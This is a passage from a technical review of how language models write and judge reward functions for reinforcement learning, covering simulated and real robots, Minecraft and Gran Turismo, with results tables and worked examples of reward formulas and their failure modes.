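| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.39) | 0.46 (0.37) |
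| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 (4.52) | 5.59 (3.40) | 6.88 (3.38) |

Cardenoso and Caarls emphasise the best searches, where LEARN-Opt beat Eureka on three tasks and the human-written reward on four. But they used their own measures to identify the best of the ten searches, and an engineer without such a measure would need another way to choose. The average search did worse than the human-written reward on every task.

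In LEARN-Opt, judging candidates by the model's own metrics worked about as well as using a human-written measure on some tasks and clearly worse on others. With the human-written measure, the ant ran at 7.01 on average instead of 5.30, and the quadcopter stayed much closer to its goal. The humanoid and cabinet results hardly changed, and pole balancing got slightly worse.

Cardenoso and Caarls checked whether LEARN-Opt chose the same winner as the human-written measure in 150 sets of trained candidates. Agreement improved as they added analysers, but going beyond three helped little. Agreement fell when each analyser used more metrics, which suggests that the extra metrics mostly added noise.

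All five goals are easy to turn into numbers. Given the goal "run forward as fast as possible", a model will probably measure forward speed. The results are less informative about goals such as a natural gait or considerate driving, where people most need an alternative to writing the measure themselves.

### The Reward Design Agent: watching the robot

The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, judges candidates using images of the robot as well as simulator data. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with components for them. After training, it examines images from three rollouts per candidate and scores each subtask as 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, with a short explanation. The system selects the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 then rewrites any subtask that proved too vague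 and changes the reward code to fix the failures it found.

In the package task, the instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to the goal. Under one early policy, the robot leaned its torso on the package to push it. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and wrote that the reward for moving the package had outweighed the reward for using both hands. The new code multiplied the forward-motion reward by the contact score of the weaker hand. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the robot gets only a tenth of the forward-motion reward. Eureka's feedback would contain a low value for hand contact, but no description of the robot leaning on the package.

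Lee and colleagues tested their method on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill3 and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They gave Eureka the same model, instructions and training budget. Each simulator's own check determined success. To measure alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos from 1 to 5, then rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1.

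| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The two automatic methods performed similarly on the tabletop tasks, although only the Reward Design Agent learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, watching the robot greatly improved alignment but barely changed the success rate. After the second round, the robot in the package task succeeded every time, but its alignment was only 0.30. Its alignment later rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's robot.

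The alignment scale is unclear. Lee and colleagues write that they divided the ratings by 5, which would make 0.20 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task. The ranking of the methods is probably sound, but the exact values are hard to interpret.

A test on two tasks, plugging in the charger and pushing the package, added the parts of the system one at a time. Eureka had an average alignment of 0.31 and a success rate of 0.50. Continuing training from the previous round's best policy raised these to 0.35 and 0.55. Adding the visual analysis, which serves as the judge, raised them to 0.82 and 0.83 and accounted for almost all of the gain in alignment. Dividing the task into subtasks brought them to 0.84 and 1.00.

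The system still needs a lot of training. A full search took 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. It also struggled when subtasks conflicted. On a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it.

### When a model judges its own rewards

In the Reward Design Agent, GPT-5 writes the subtasks and the reward code and judges the result. If it misinterprets the instruction, it may repeat the mistake at every step and give the policy a high score. A reward component that measures the wrong thing can also count as evidence that the robot did well, because the judging prompt includes the reward code and the recorded component values, with directions to use those values when classifying success. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates also favours those the judge overrates.

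Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings to reduce this bias. It received only the video and the instruction, so misleading reward values could not affect its ratings. The improvement in alignment is therefore not just a result of GPT-5 rating its own reward values favorably. However, both models come from OpenAI and may share some blind spots, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. The simulators' success checks do not depend on either model, but they cannot detect whether a robot pushed a package gently.

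The more direct comparisons, with people in Gran Turismo and with human-written measures in LEARN-Opt, suggest that a model's judgement is often good enough to guide a search, though worse than what it replaces. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a judge's errors build up over repeated rounds. Its robot-arm and driving policies improve by training on their own experience, and a learned judge inside the loop decides whether to keep each new version. The researchers added a second, "sealed" judge that the training process could neither observe nor influence.

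A misleading gain can be divided into judge error and a transfer gap. Suppose the scores from the judge inside the loop rise by 0.10, the true improvement on the same test conditions is 0.04, and performance under new conditions falls by 0.02. The judge error is the amount by which the judge overstates the improvement, 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The transfer gap is the difference between the true improvement on the test conditions and the change under new conditions, 0.04 − (−0.02) = 0.06.

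In one round of the robot-arm experiment, the learned judge accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts as successes. In driving, 10 of 45 rounds showed a gain according to the loop's own judge but a loss according to the sealed judge. In a driving loop that could make real progress, the policy's score on a standard driving measure rose from 0.638 to 0.649 when the loop's own judge was used to make decisions, and to 0.674 when the sealed judge was used. The choice of judge made less difference to the final robot-arm policies, which improved either way.

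This evidence is indirect because these judges learned from the loop's own data, whereas GPT-5 stays fixed during a reward search. Still, it supports checking the final policy with a judge that had no part in the search. A more accurate judge would not remove the transfer gap. In one set of driving runs, Huang and colleagues calculated that even a judge with no errors on the loop's own data would have kept 8 of 15 policies that did worse in an unfamiliar city. The same could happen with a perfect fitness measure if the search tests policies only under familiar conditions.

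## Robots: manipulation, walking and transfer to hardware

Most of the evidence for generated reward functions comes from simulated robots, including all 29 of Eureka's tasks and all 16 of the Reward Design Agent's. Simulators suit the method because they can run many copies of a robot at once, so a search can train hundreds of policies within days. They also give the exact position of every object, so reward code can measure the distance from gripper to cube without a camera. Many robot tasks also have a success test that fits in a line of code, such as whether the cube is within 2 cm of its goal.

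A physical robot runs in real time, needs cameras to find objects, and can damage itself while it practises. Researchers therefore usually train the policy in simulation and then copy it to the robot.

### Text2Reward in simulation

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 tasks in which simulated robots handle objects, for example opening a drawer, turning a tap or pushing a chair. On 13 of them, policies trained on GPT-4's reward functions did about as well as policies trained on human-written ones, or better. They did better on four of those 13, learning faster to open a cabinet door and press a handle, and succeeding more often at picking up a cube and opening a drawer.

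The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the human-written rewards. But GPT-4's win on the cabinet door task is partly due to an easier goal. The human-written reward includes a last stage in which the robot steadies the door. GPT-4's code left that stage out, so the policy had less to learn and finished the task slightly differently.

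Xie and colleagues also asked for six behaviours that had no human-written reward. The robots were the one-legged Hopper, which moves in two dimensions, and the four-legged Ant.

| Robot | Behaviour | Successes in 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Move forward | 100 |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99 |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100 |
| Ant | Move forward | 94 |
| Ant | Lie down | 98 |
| Ant | Wave a leg | 95 |

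The researchers judged success by watching the videos and agreeing on a verdict. This is reasonable for a back flip, which is easy to recognise, but less so for "lie down", where the number of successes depends on what the judges accepted. When the Ant lay down the wrong way up, GPT-4 corrected the reward function after one sentence of feedback.

Human comments also helped with stacking one cube on another, which GPT-4's first attempts did not solve reliably. The person giving feedback saw a video of the policy and its learning curve, but no code. After two rounds of comments, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from an expert's example for another task, and rose less without the example. The test used three reward functions for each starting point. The researchers wrote the comments, so ordinary users might do less well.

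### Rewarding progress through stages

The example helped with stacking partly because it showed GPT-4 how to divide a task into stages. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes that division part of the method. GPT-4o lists the stages of a task in a "verb + noun" form, such as "move to object", "grasp object", "move to goal" and "release object". It then writes one function that identifies the current stage from the positions of the robot and object, and another that measures progress within that stage.

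Total progress Φ is the number of finished stages plus the finished share of the current one. Halfway through the third stage, Φ is 2.5. The reward for each step uses Φ as the potential in the shaping formula that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe, and adds a bonus for success:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus

With γ = 0.99, a step that raises Φ from 2.50 to 2.60 gives a reward of 0.074, while standing still at 2.50 gives a reward of −0.025. A robot therefore gains nothing by hovering beside the cube. The policy also receives the name of the current stage, which a language encoder converts into numbers.

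Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten Meta-World and five ManiSkill tasks, all simulated, with five training runs each. On two of the hardest, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their method's success rate was close to 100%. The comparison methods, including Text2Reward and the human-written baseline, stayed below 15%. Removing the stage names slowed learning, but the method still did better than Text2Reward, so a good part of the gain comes from the reward itself.

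In another test, they gave the agent Φ itself as the reward at every step instead of the change in Φ. The total reward kept rising, but the success rate rose and then fell. Their printed code for moving an object to a goal may explain why. Φ can be well above 2 while the robot carries the object, but it is set to 1 on arrival. A robot that receives Φ at every step therefore gets more reward by holding the object just short of the goal. With the potential-based reward, a drop in Φ from 2.6 to 1 lowers the total reward by about 1.6, but only once, and the success bonus can make up for it.

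The same code also measures progress towards the object incorrectly. It divides the gripper's current distance from the object by what should be the starting distance, but it calculates both from the gripper's current position. The two distances therefore stay equal until the object moves, and until then progress is 0 however close the gripper gets. Ng, Harada and Russell's proof concerns which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it, so it does not rule out this kind of error.

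### What changes on a real robot

A policy that works in simulation receives different inputs on hardware. Text2Reward's policies take the exact position of each cube as input. For a test on a real Franka arm, Xie and colleagues used an image model to outline each cube in a camera picture, combined the outline with depth measurements, and estimated the cube's position from the part of its surface that the camera could see. They also calibrated the setup and added random noise to prepare the policy for errors. The arm picked up a cube and stacked one cube on another, which shows that transfer is possible. The success rate is unknown because Xie and colleagues give only pictures and videos and don't report the number of attempts.

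The real robot's friction, weight, motor strength and joint stiffness also never quite match the simulator's values, and a policy may have come to depend on those values.

The reward function can make this worse. Training favours whatever motion scores highest in the simulator, even if it overloads the motors, because simulated motors do not burn out. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) saw this in *DrEureka* when they used the original Eureka to make a Go1, a small four-legged robot, run at 2 m/s. The reward function rewarded speed and mildly penalised abrupt changes in the motor commands and rotation of the body. In simulation the robot reached 1.83 m/s by dragging its hip and three of its feet along the ground, but the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

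### DrEureka: safer rewards and varied physics

DrEureka changes both the reward function and the simulated physics. It uses domain randomisation, an established technique that varies friction, weight and other simulator values during training so that the policy learns to cope with different conditions. Engineers normally choose the range for each value by hand. The policy may fail on hardware if the ranges are too narrow, or learn nothing if they are too wide.

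1. GPT-4 searches for a reward function as in Eureka, but the prompt also contains safety instructions.
2. A program runs the resulting policy in altered simulations, changing one physical value at a time, and records the range in which the policy still works.
3. GPT-4 chooses which values to vary and picks a range for each within those limits. It does this 16 times.
4. The system trains policies with each of the 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers try them all on the robot.

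The safety instructions for running specify a torso height of 0.34 m, an upright body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4's final reward function has one component for each of these requirements and one for speed, so GPT-4 wrote formulas for an idea of safe running that a person had supplied.

GPT-4 multiplied the components instead of adding them, which makes it hard to trade safety for speed. The height component is exp(−5 × error in metres), so a robot that runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 20 cm too low gets at most 37% of the full reward. It gets nothing while any joint is beyond its limit. In simulation, the robot trained with the new reward function ran at 1.70 m/s, slightly slower than the one trained with plain Eureka's. On hardware, it ran at 1.21 m/s even when trained without randomised physics.

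The table shows the results on a real 5-metre track. Every row from the third onwards uses the reward function with safety components.

| Setup | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka, no randomisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Full ranges from step 2 | 1.43 | 4.33 |
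| Random choice within those ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's choice without step 2 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka, average | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best | 1.83 | 5.00 |

With the same human-chosen ranges, the generated reward function did about as well as the human-written one (1.35 and 1.32 m/s). Most of DrEureka's lead over the human design therefore came from the ranges GPT-4 chose for the physical values. GPT-4 gave sensible reasons for its choices, such as varying gravity only a little to imitate gentle slopes. But it needed the limits from step 2. When it received only the names of the physical values, 15 of the 16 policies made the robot move jerkily and dangerously, and many triggered the motors' protective shutdown.

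The average is a fairer comparison than the best result, because Ma and colleagues found the best policy by testing all of them on the robot. They acknowledge that they cannot pick it beforehand. They trained three policies for each set of ranges but do not clearly state how many real runs each policy had. The average comes from at least 16 runs, or 48 if they tried every policy once.

In a second test, a robot hand had to turn a cube in its palm for 20 seconds without seeing it. The human-designed policy turned the cube 3.24 radians, about half a turn, while DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns. The average DrEureka policy was also faster than the human-designed one, turning the cube 4.67 radians, but it dropped the cube after 16 seconds, whereas the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

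The third task, walking on top of an inflated yoga ball, had no earlier design to compare with. The simulator treats the ball as a solid object, so Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt that the real one is hollow and bouncy. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, while a person held a level leash to keep the robot in the area. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for over four minutes. Ma and colleagues do not give the number of attempts for either setting.

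### ARCHIE: a large reward for finishing

Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, wanted a reward function that works at the first attempt, without a search. In their system, ARCHIE, GPT-4 writes the reward components for partial progress and also turns a person's description of success and failure into code. A fixed formula then sets the reward for success:

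10 × T × max(B, 1)

T is the maximum number of steps in an attempt, and B is the sum of the positive components at the moment of success. With T = 1,000 and B = 2, success earns 20,000, while a robot that collected 2 at every step without finishing would get 2,000. This difference removes most of the incentive to stop halfway, as the badly weighted cabinet robot did, provided the positive components peak when the task is complete.

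Turcato and colleagues compared this with reward functions that GPT-4 wrote without the formula, on three simple tasks in a two-dimensional simulation. They generated ten reward functions of each kind per task and trained ten policies on each. Training solved all three tasks consistently with the formula, but results varied much more without it. They then trained policies for ten simulated tasks with an ABB YuMi, a two-armed robot, and reached high success rates on most of them. Policies trained with a simple reward based only on distances solved just a few.

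The hardware evidence is weaker. The real robot followed trajectories the policy had produced in simulation, so the demonstrations show that the arms can carry out the motions, but not whether the policy would react correctly if an object slipped. Turcato and colleagues provide photographs and a video of some of the tasks, but no trial counts or success rates.

### Hardware tests in 2026

In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses language model agents to set up a simulator, build the task, write the reward function and run the training. They built four tasks in each of four simulators and tested every resulting policy ten times on real robots, for 160 trials in all. To match the simulator to the robot, the system searched for physical values that reproduced recordings of real movements. People supplied the recordings and helped set the ranges for randomisation.

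The table shows results from IsaacLab, the simulator with the best transfer, and MJLab, the one with the worst.

| Task | IsaacLab, simulated | IsaacLab, real | MJLab, simulated | MJLab, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 89% | 5 of 10 | 22% | 1 of 10 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 94% | 6 of 10 | 12% | 0 of 10 |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% | 8 of 10 | 100% | 2 of 10 |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 97% | 9 of 10 | 0% | 0 of 10 |

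Policies from the other two simulators each succeeded in 25 of 40 real trials. Both box-lifting policies were perfect in simulation, but one succeeded four times as often as the other on the robot, so a high simulated score is a poor guide to transfer. The real figures are also rough, since five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 80%, whereas each simulated figure comes from more than 20,000 rollouts.

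Li and colleagues also compared HARBOR with Eureka and REvolve in IsaacLab, using the same language model and the same amount of time. HARBOR's policy succeeded at stacking three cubes 89% of the time, while the others never did. But only HARBOR had access to human-written advice on building rewards in stages. On a simpler cube-pushing task, removing such advice from HARBOR, along with templates and reference material, cut the share of successful reward designs from nine in ten to two in ten.

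*RoboStep* (2026) tests rewards for individual steps of a task, together with a model that tracks the current step while the robot works. Across four tasks, giving the policy the current step raised average success from 25.3% to 36.8% in simulation and from 16.7% to 25.0% on the real robot, where most attempts still failed.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a safer test, in which no trained policy controls the robot. People remotely controlled a real robot through successful and failed attempts, and the researchers checked whether the generated reward functions gave the successes a higher average reward per step. Reward functions from a plain prompt ranked a success above a failure 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 96.5% for those from the paper's method. The test can rule out a bad reward function before training, but it could still pass one like the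 badly weighted cabinet reward.

### Letting the model write the controller

A language model can also write the code that moves the robot instead of a reward function. In ARCHIE's simulated tests, GPT-4 wrote ten such programs for each of the ten tasks, and none of them solved its task. But GPT-4 had no chance to revise the programs after they failed.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) adds that step. After each attempt, the programming agent Claude Code receives pictures and a log of what happened, works out what went wrong and rewrites the controller. The robot is a simulated arm that finds objects with a camera and never receives their exact positions.

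| Task | Success rate | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 3 |
| Put a can in a bin | 100% | 2 |
| Stack two cubes | 91% | 20 |

On the can task, the first program searched for a silver object, but the can appeared red in the camera image. The next version detected red but confused the can with a red marker on the bin. On the stacking task, the agent traced errors of 5 to 8 cm to a wrong sign in the formula that converts image positions to locations in space, a mistake that a new reward function would not have corrected. In the remaining failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube, a problem the agent recognised but never solved.

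Each revision with this method needs one model call and one attempt by the robot, while Text2Reward needed between half an hour and ten hours of training per policy, and a full Eureka search trains dozens of policies. Kumar accepts that reinforcement learning may reach higher performance when training is feasible. The method depends heavily on the agent. OpenAI's Codex, with the same number of attempts, solved none of the three tasks.

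On a real robot, repeated attempts with untested code can cause collisions. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) therefore let an agent first develop a collection of control functions in simulation, then gave it five real trials per task, about ten minutes of robot time. After each trial, the agent corrected the simulator and used it to test possible repairs. A person reset the scene between trials.

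The finished programs stowed plates in 10 of 10 trials, folded a towel in 8 of 10, and scanned and stowed two objects in 8 of 10. A baseline modelled on DrEureka, but not adjusted using real trials, succeeded in 2 of 30. This suggests that a few real trials help a great deal, though it is little evidence about running, where DrEureka did well. In simulated barcode scanning, Hu and colleagues also found that switching the language model from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 67% to 82%.

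For grasping, folding and placing objects, written controllers now look like a strong alternative to generated rewards, often requiring fewer resources. Neither Kumar nor Hu and colleagues tested running or balancing, where the robot must correct its movements many times a second and the right corrections are hard to write down. The evidence for reward functions is still stronger on those tasks, and it includes the robot on the yoga ball.

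## Video games: Minecraft, Gran Turismo and content generation

A policy for a video game can run in the same software it was trained in, so it does not have to transfer to hardware. But a game's score often does not measure what the game's designer wants.

### Why designers want a style of play

A robot arm is usually better if it succeeds more often, but a game opponent also has to be enjoyable to play against, and one that always wins may be less enjoyable. Predictable opponents are also a problem. Nair and Karim (2026) write in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* that scripted enemies follow fixed patterns, which experienced players learn to exploit within minutes. Reinforcement learning does not fully solve this, because a trained policy normally stops changing once training ends.

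Designers may also want several characters that play differently. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), from Electronic Arts and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, mention a cautious driver and a driver who prefers one side of the road. Each style needs its own reward function, and there is rarely an obvious fitness measure for a style such as cautious driving. The team also notes that a new level or a change to the game's physics can make carefully tuned rewards unsuitable, so studios have to repeat the tuning during development.

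### Auto MC-Reward: designer, critic and analyser

Diamonds in Minecraft are rare and deep underground, so a sparse reward for finding one gives very little feedback. In Auto MC-Reward, Li and colleagues use GPT-4 in three roles to write a denser reward.

- *Reward Designer* writes the reward function. It first explains its plan in comments, and the code can store values from one step to the next, such as the last distance to a tree.
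- *Reward Critic* checks the code for errors and compares it with the comments. It can send the code back up to three times before training.
- *Trajectory Analyser* receives the success rate and data from ten failed attempts after training, and suggests what to change. It never receives the reward code.

The designer writes a sparse function, which covers success and disasters such as death, and a dense function for progress along the way. A fixed formula combines them:

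R = sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

The sign function sgn returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero, so a sparse value of 100 counts the same as 1. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that GPT-4 could focus on which situations matter rather than the size of each reward.

The numbers GPT-4 chooses within the dense function still matter, because the function adds its components before the formula takes the sign of the total. In one printed version for the diamond search, getting closer to a visible diamond adds 1, visible lava subtracts 1, losing health subtracts 1, and looking up or steeply down subtracts 2.

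| What happens in one step | Sparse | Dense | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to a diamond, no lava in view | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Closer to a diamond, lava in view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lava in view, no diamond | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Looking up, nothing in view | 0 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Reaches the diamond | 100 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Dies in lava | −100 | −2 | −1.1 |

The dense reward can outweigh the reward for reaching the diamond, even with the factor of 0.1, because an agent can collect it at every step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, earning 0.1 at every step indefinitely adds up to 10, while reaching the diamond gives about 1. An agent that finds an easy way to keep earning the dense reward therefore gains little by looking for diamonds.

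The critic catches some mistakes but misses others. In a printed transcript, it flagged code that compared the agent's health with a stored value that did not exist yet, which would have caused an error at the first step. But it passed the corrected code even though the last line swapped the two weights, giving 1 for each step towards a diamond and only 0.1 for reaching it. It passed the same mistake again after the next revision. Its prompt contained the correct formula and an instruction to check the requirements, so catching this error was part of its task.

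### Pacing, lava and looking away

Li and colleagues describe three revisions to the reward function during the diamond search. The first version rewarded the agent for moving, and the agent learned to walk back and forth on the spot. After the analyser reported this, the designer changed the code to reward visiting new places.

The agent then kept dying in lava. The reward function already had a penalty for losing health, but the agent still did not learn to avoid lava. Lava kills quickly, so the penalty probably came too late for the agent to learn which earlier step had been the mistake. After the analyser's report, the designer added a penalty for having lava in view.

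The agent responded to that penalty by turning its head up or down until the lava disappeared from view, which ended the penalty but also stopped it from exploring. The designer then penalised extreme head angles. After this third revision the agent turned left or right, away from the lava, and carried on digging.

The printed code shows where the looking-away problem came from. The comment above the lava penalty refers to an agent that is "close to lava", but the code only checks whether lava appears in the list of visible blocks, which can include blocks up to 64 metres away. The list also gives each block's distance, so the code could have penalised only nearby lava. An agent could still have escaped that penalty by looking away, because the list leaves out anything outside its field of view, but it would have had no reason to look away from lava at a safe distance.

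The analyser receives only the last 32 steps of each failed attempt, which can last 60,000 steps. Breaking a single block takes about 60 steps. The last 32 steps are enough to identify a death in lava, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they are too few to detect slower failures, such as circling around lava or never entering new areas.

### What the Minecraft results support

Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained a model to imitate about 153 hours of play by GITM, an earlier system that combines a language model's plans with hand-written control scripts. This model could already walk, dig and sometimes find diamonds. The table shows how it did on the diamond search before and after reinforcement learning with different rewards.

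| Setup | Success | Death | Escape from lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Sparse reward | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Designer | 35.1% | 58.2% | 30.4% |
| Designer and critic | 40.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| Designer and analyser | 43.1% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% |

Training on the designer's first reward function made the agent slightly worse than no further training. Training on the sparse reward made it much worse. The agent got stuck in one place, often looking upwards, which explains why it rarely died.

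The full system raised the success rate by 6.3 percentage points over imitation. Escapes from lava improved most clearly, and most of that gain came when the analyser was added. The critic raised the designer's success rate by 5.4 points without the analyser but by only 2.1 with it, perhaps because revisions after training correct some of the same mistakes. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so the 2.1-point gain in particular may be due to chance.

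The gains were much larger on tasks that the imitation model rarely completed. On the plains, where trees are scarce, the agent reached a tree in 73.4% of attempts, up from 2.5%. It reached a cow in 56.3% of attempts, up from 22.4%.

Li and colleagues also trained agents with MineCLIP, a vision-language model, using its score for how well the screen image matches the task text as the reward. The generated code did better than MineCLIP, which reached 65.6% for trees, 44.9% for cows and 40.5% for the diamond search. But the code had an advantage because it received the exact distance to the nearest tree or cow, while MineCLIP had only the image. In tunnels, where most images look alike, MineCLIP barely improved on imitation.

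The hardest test was obtaining a diamond from the beginning of the game. The agent has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and then dig down. Li and colleagues used generated rewards to improve four of these stages: wood, stone, iron ore and diamond. In forests, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 36.5%. On the plains, where the imitation model could not get past the first stage, it rose from 0% to 28.1%.

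For comparison, Auto MC-Reward lists 20.0% for VPT, an earlier agent trained on videos of human play, and 55.0% for GITM. The comparison is rough because the systems receive different information. GITM can detect blocks not visible on the screen, and Auto MC-Reward's agent learned its basic skills from GITM's play. The results show that generated rewards can improve a capable agent and fix a stage where it fails, but they give little evidence about learning Minecraft from scratch.

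### The Gran Turismo system

Auto MC-Reward's performance could be measured by counting diamonds. Ma and colleagues had no such measure for their Gran Turismo 7 system, which had to win races with good sportsmanship. They compared their agents with GT Sophy, a Sony AI agent that has beaten top human players. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined Sophy's reward function over a long period.

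One run of the system has four rounds, each with these steps.

1. GPT-4o describes the reward components in plain English, then turns them into code with a weight for each. It writes ten reward functions in this way.
2. A filter, described below, keeps the five that best match earlier choices by the judge.
3. The system trains one policy on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model, compares every pair of policies, and the system ranks the policies from these choices.
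5. A person watches the winner and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt together with the winner's code and its recorded component values.

Training uses the most resources. A full Sophy agent takes about ten days to train on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search therefore stops each candidate after a fifth of the usual training, which would be about two days on the same equipment. From the second round on, training also reuses recorded experience from the previous winner, which speeds up the early stages. Even so, the 20 candidates in one search need about four times as much training as one Sophy agent, and the final reward function then gets a full training run.

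To test the final policies, Ma and colleagues ran a hundred four-lap races, starting them in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They measured how long each agent touched other cars and, because some agents gained places by taking illegal short cuts, how long it spent off the track. An agent that exceeded a limit on either measure counted as finishing last. The limits were the worst values among five Sophy agents, so Sophy could not exceed them, and they acknowledge that this favours Sophy.

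The experiment compared ten runs of the full system with two variants. One follows Text2Reward and trains a single reward function per round, and a human comments each time. The other keeps the full search but has a model write the comments.

| Result | Full system | One candidate per round | Comments by a model | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
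| Agents with better placements than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Best agent's average distance to the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m |

A human player with more than 25 years' experience of the series, ranked in the top 5% worldwide, was 549 metres from the leader on average. All three methods can therefore produce an agent that races faster than a very good amateur. In three of ten runs, the full system also improved on a reward function that experts had refined over years.

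The human comments clearly helped. If they made no difference, a split as uneven as 10 against 3 would occur only about three times in a thousand. The benefit of searching over several candidates is less certain, because a split of 3 against 1 would occur by chance more than half the time. The full system also trained five times as many candidates as the variant with one per round, but it needed no more human effort, and avoiding extra effort was the purpose of the search.

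The experiment used one car and one track, and one of the researchers wrote all the comments. That person knew both reinforcement learning and the system, so a game designer's comments might be less effective. The method does not depend on this track, but the results do not show how often it would succeed on another one.

### A judge that mostly reads data

Each judgement in Gran Turismo covers the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. The system cuts this period into 15-second clips and gives GPT-4.1 matching clips from two agents, with ten images per second and the game's data for each image. GPT-4.1 describes and compares the clips, and a language model then uses all the descriptions to pick the better agent.

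To check these choices, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from ten randomly selected rounds. They had only the videos.

| Who or what made the choice | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and data | 74.1% |
| Model with data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

Random choices would agree about half the time. Adding video to the data improved agreement by less than three percentage points, and with video alone the judge did much worse than people given the same video. Most of its accuracy therefore came from data fields such as speed and position. This is not a problem for a game studio, which has such data for its own game, but it would be for somebody who had only recordings.

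### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The filter in step 2 tries to recognise bad reward functions before training. It uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced to measure how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. The person compares pairs of behaviours, and the reward function ranks the same pairs by total discounted reward. The coefficient is

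(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and Y is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a driving task. The total reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for leaving the car parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten gets an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than the reward for leaving the car parked. Suppose a person would rather leave the car parked than accept that risk.

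| Rank | Person | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe trip | Safe trip (10) |
| 2 | Parked | Crash in one trip of ten (4) |
| 3 | Crash in one trip of ten | Parked (0) |
| 4 | Certain crash | Certain crash (−50) |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If the crash penalty were 90 instead of 50, the risky driver and the parked car would both score 0, and the coefficient would be 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91. With any larger penalty, it would be 1.

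The calculation needs no training and no correct reward function for comparison. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping, the safe form of added reward from the first section, leaves the coefficient unchanged as long as the behaviours share the same distribution of starting states. In a study, they asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for the grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Access to the coefficient raised the participants' rate of picking a reward function that trained a good policy by 41%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula to compare individual runs.

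Ma and colleagues use a simpler version without ties. If a reward function agrees with the judge on 7 of 10 recorded choices, its coefficient is (2 × 7 − 10) / 10 = 0.4. They compare average reward per step instead of total reward because their recorded runs differ in length.

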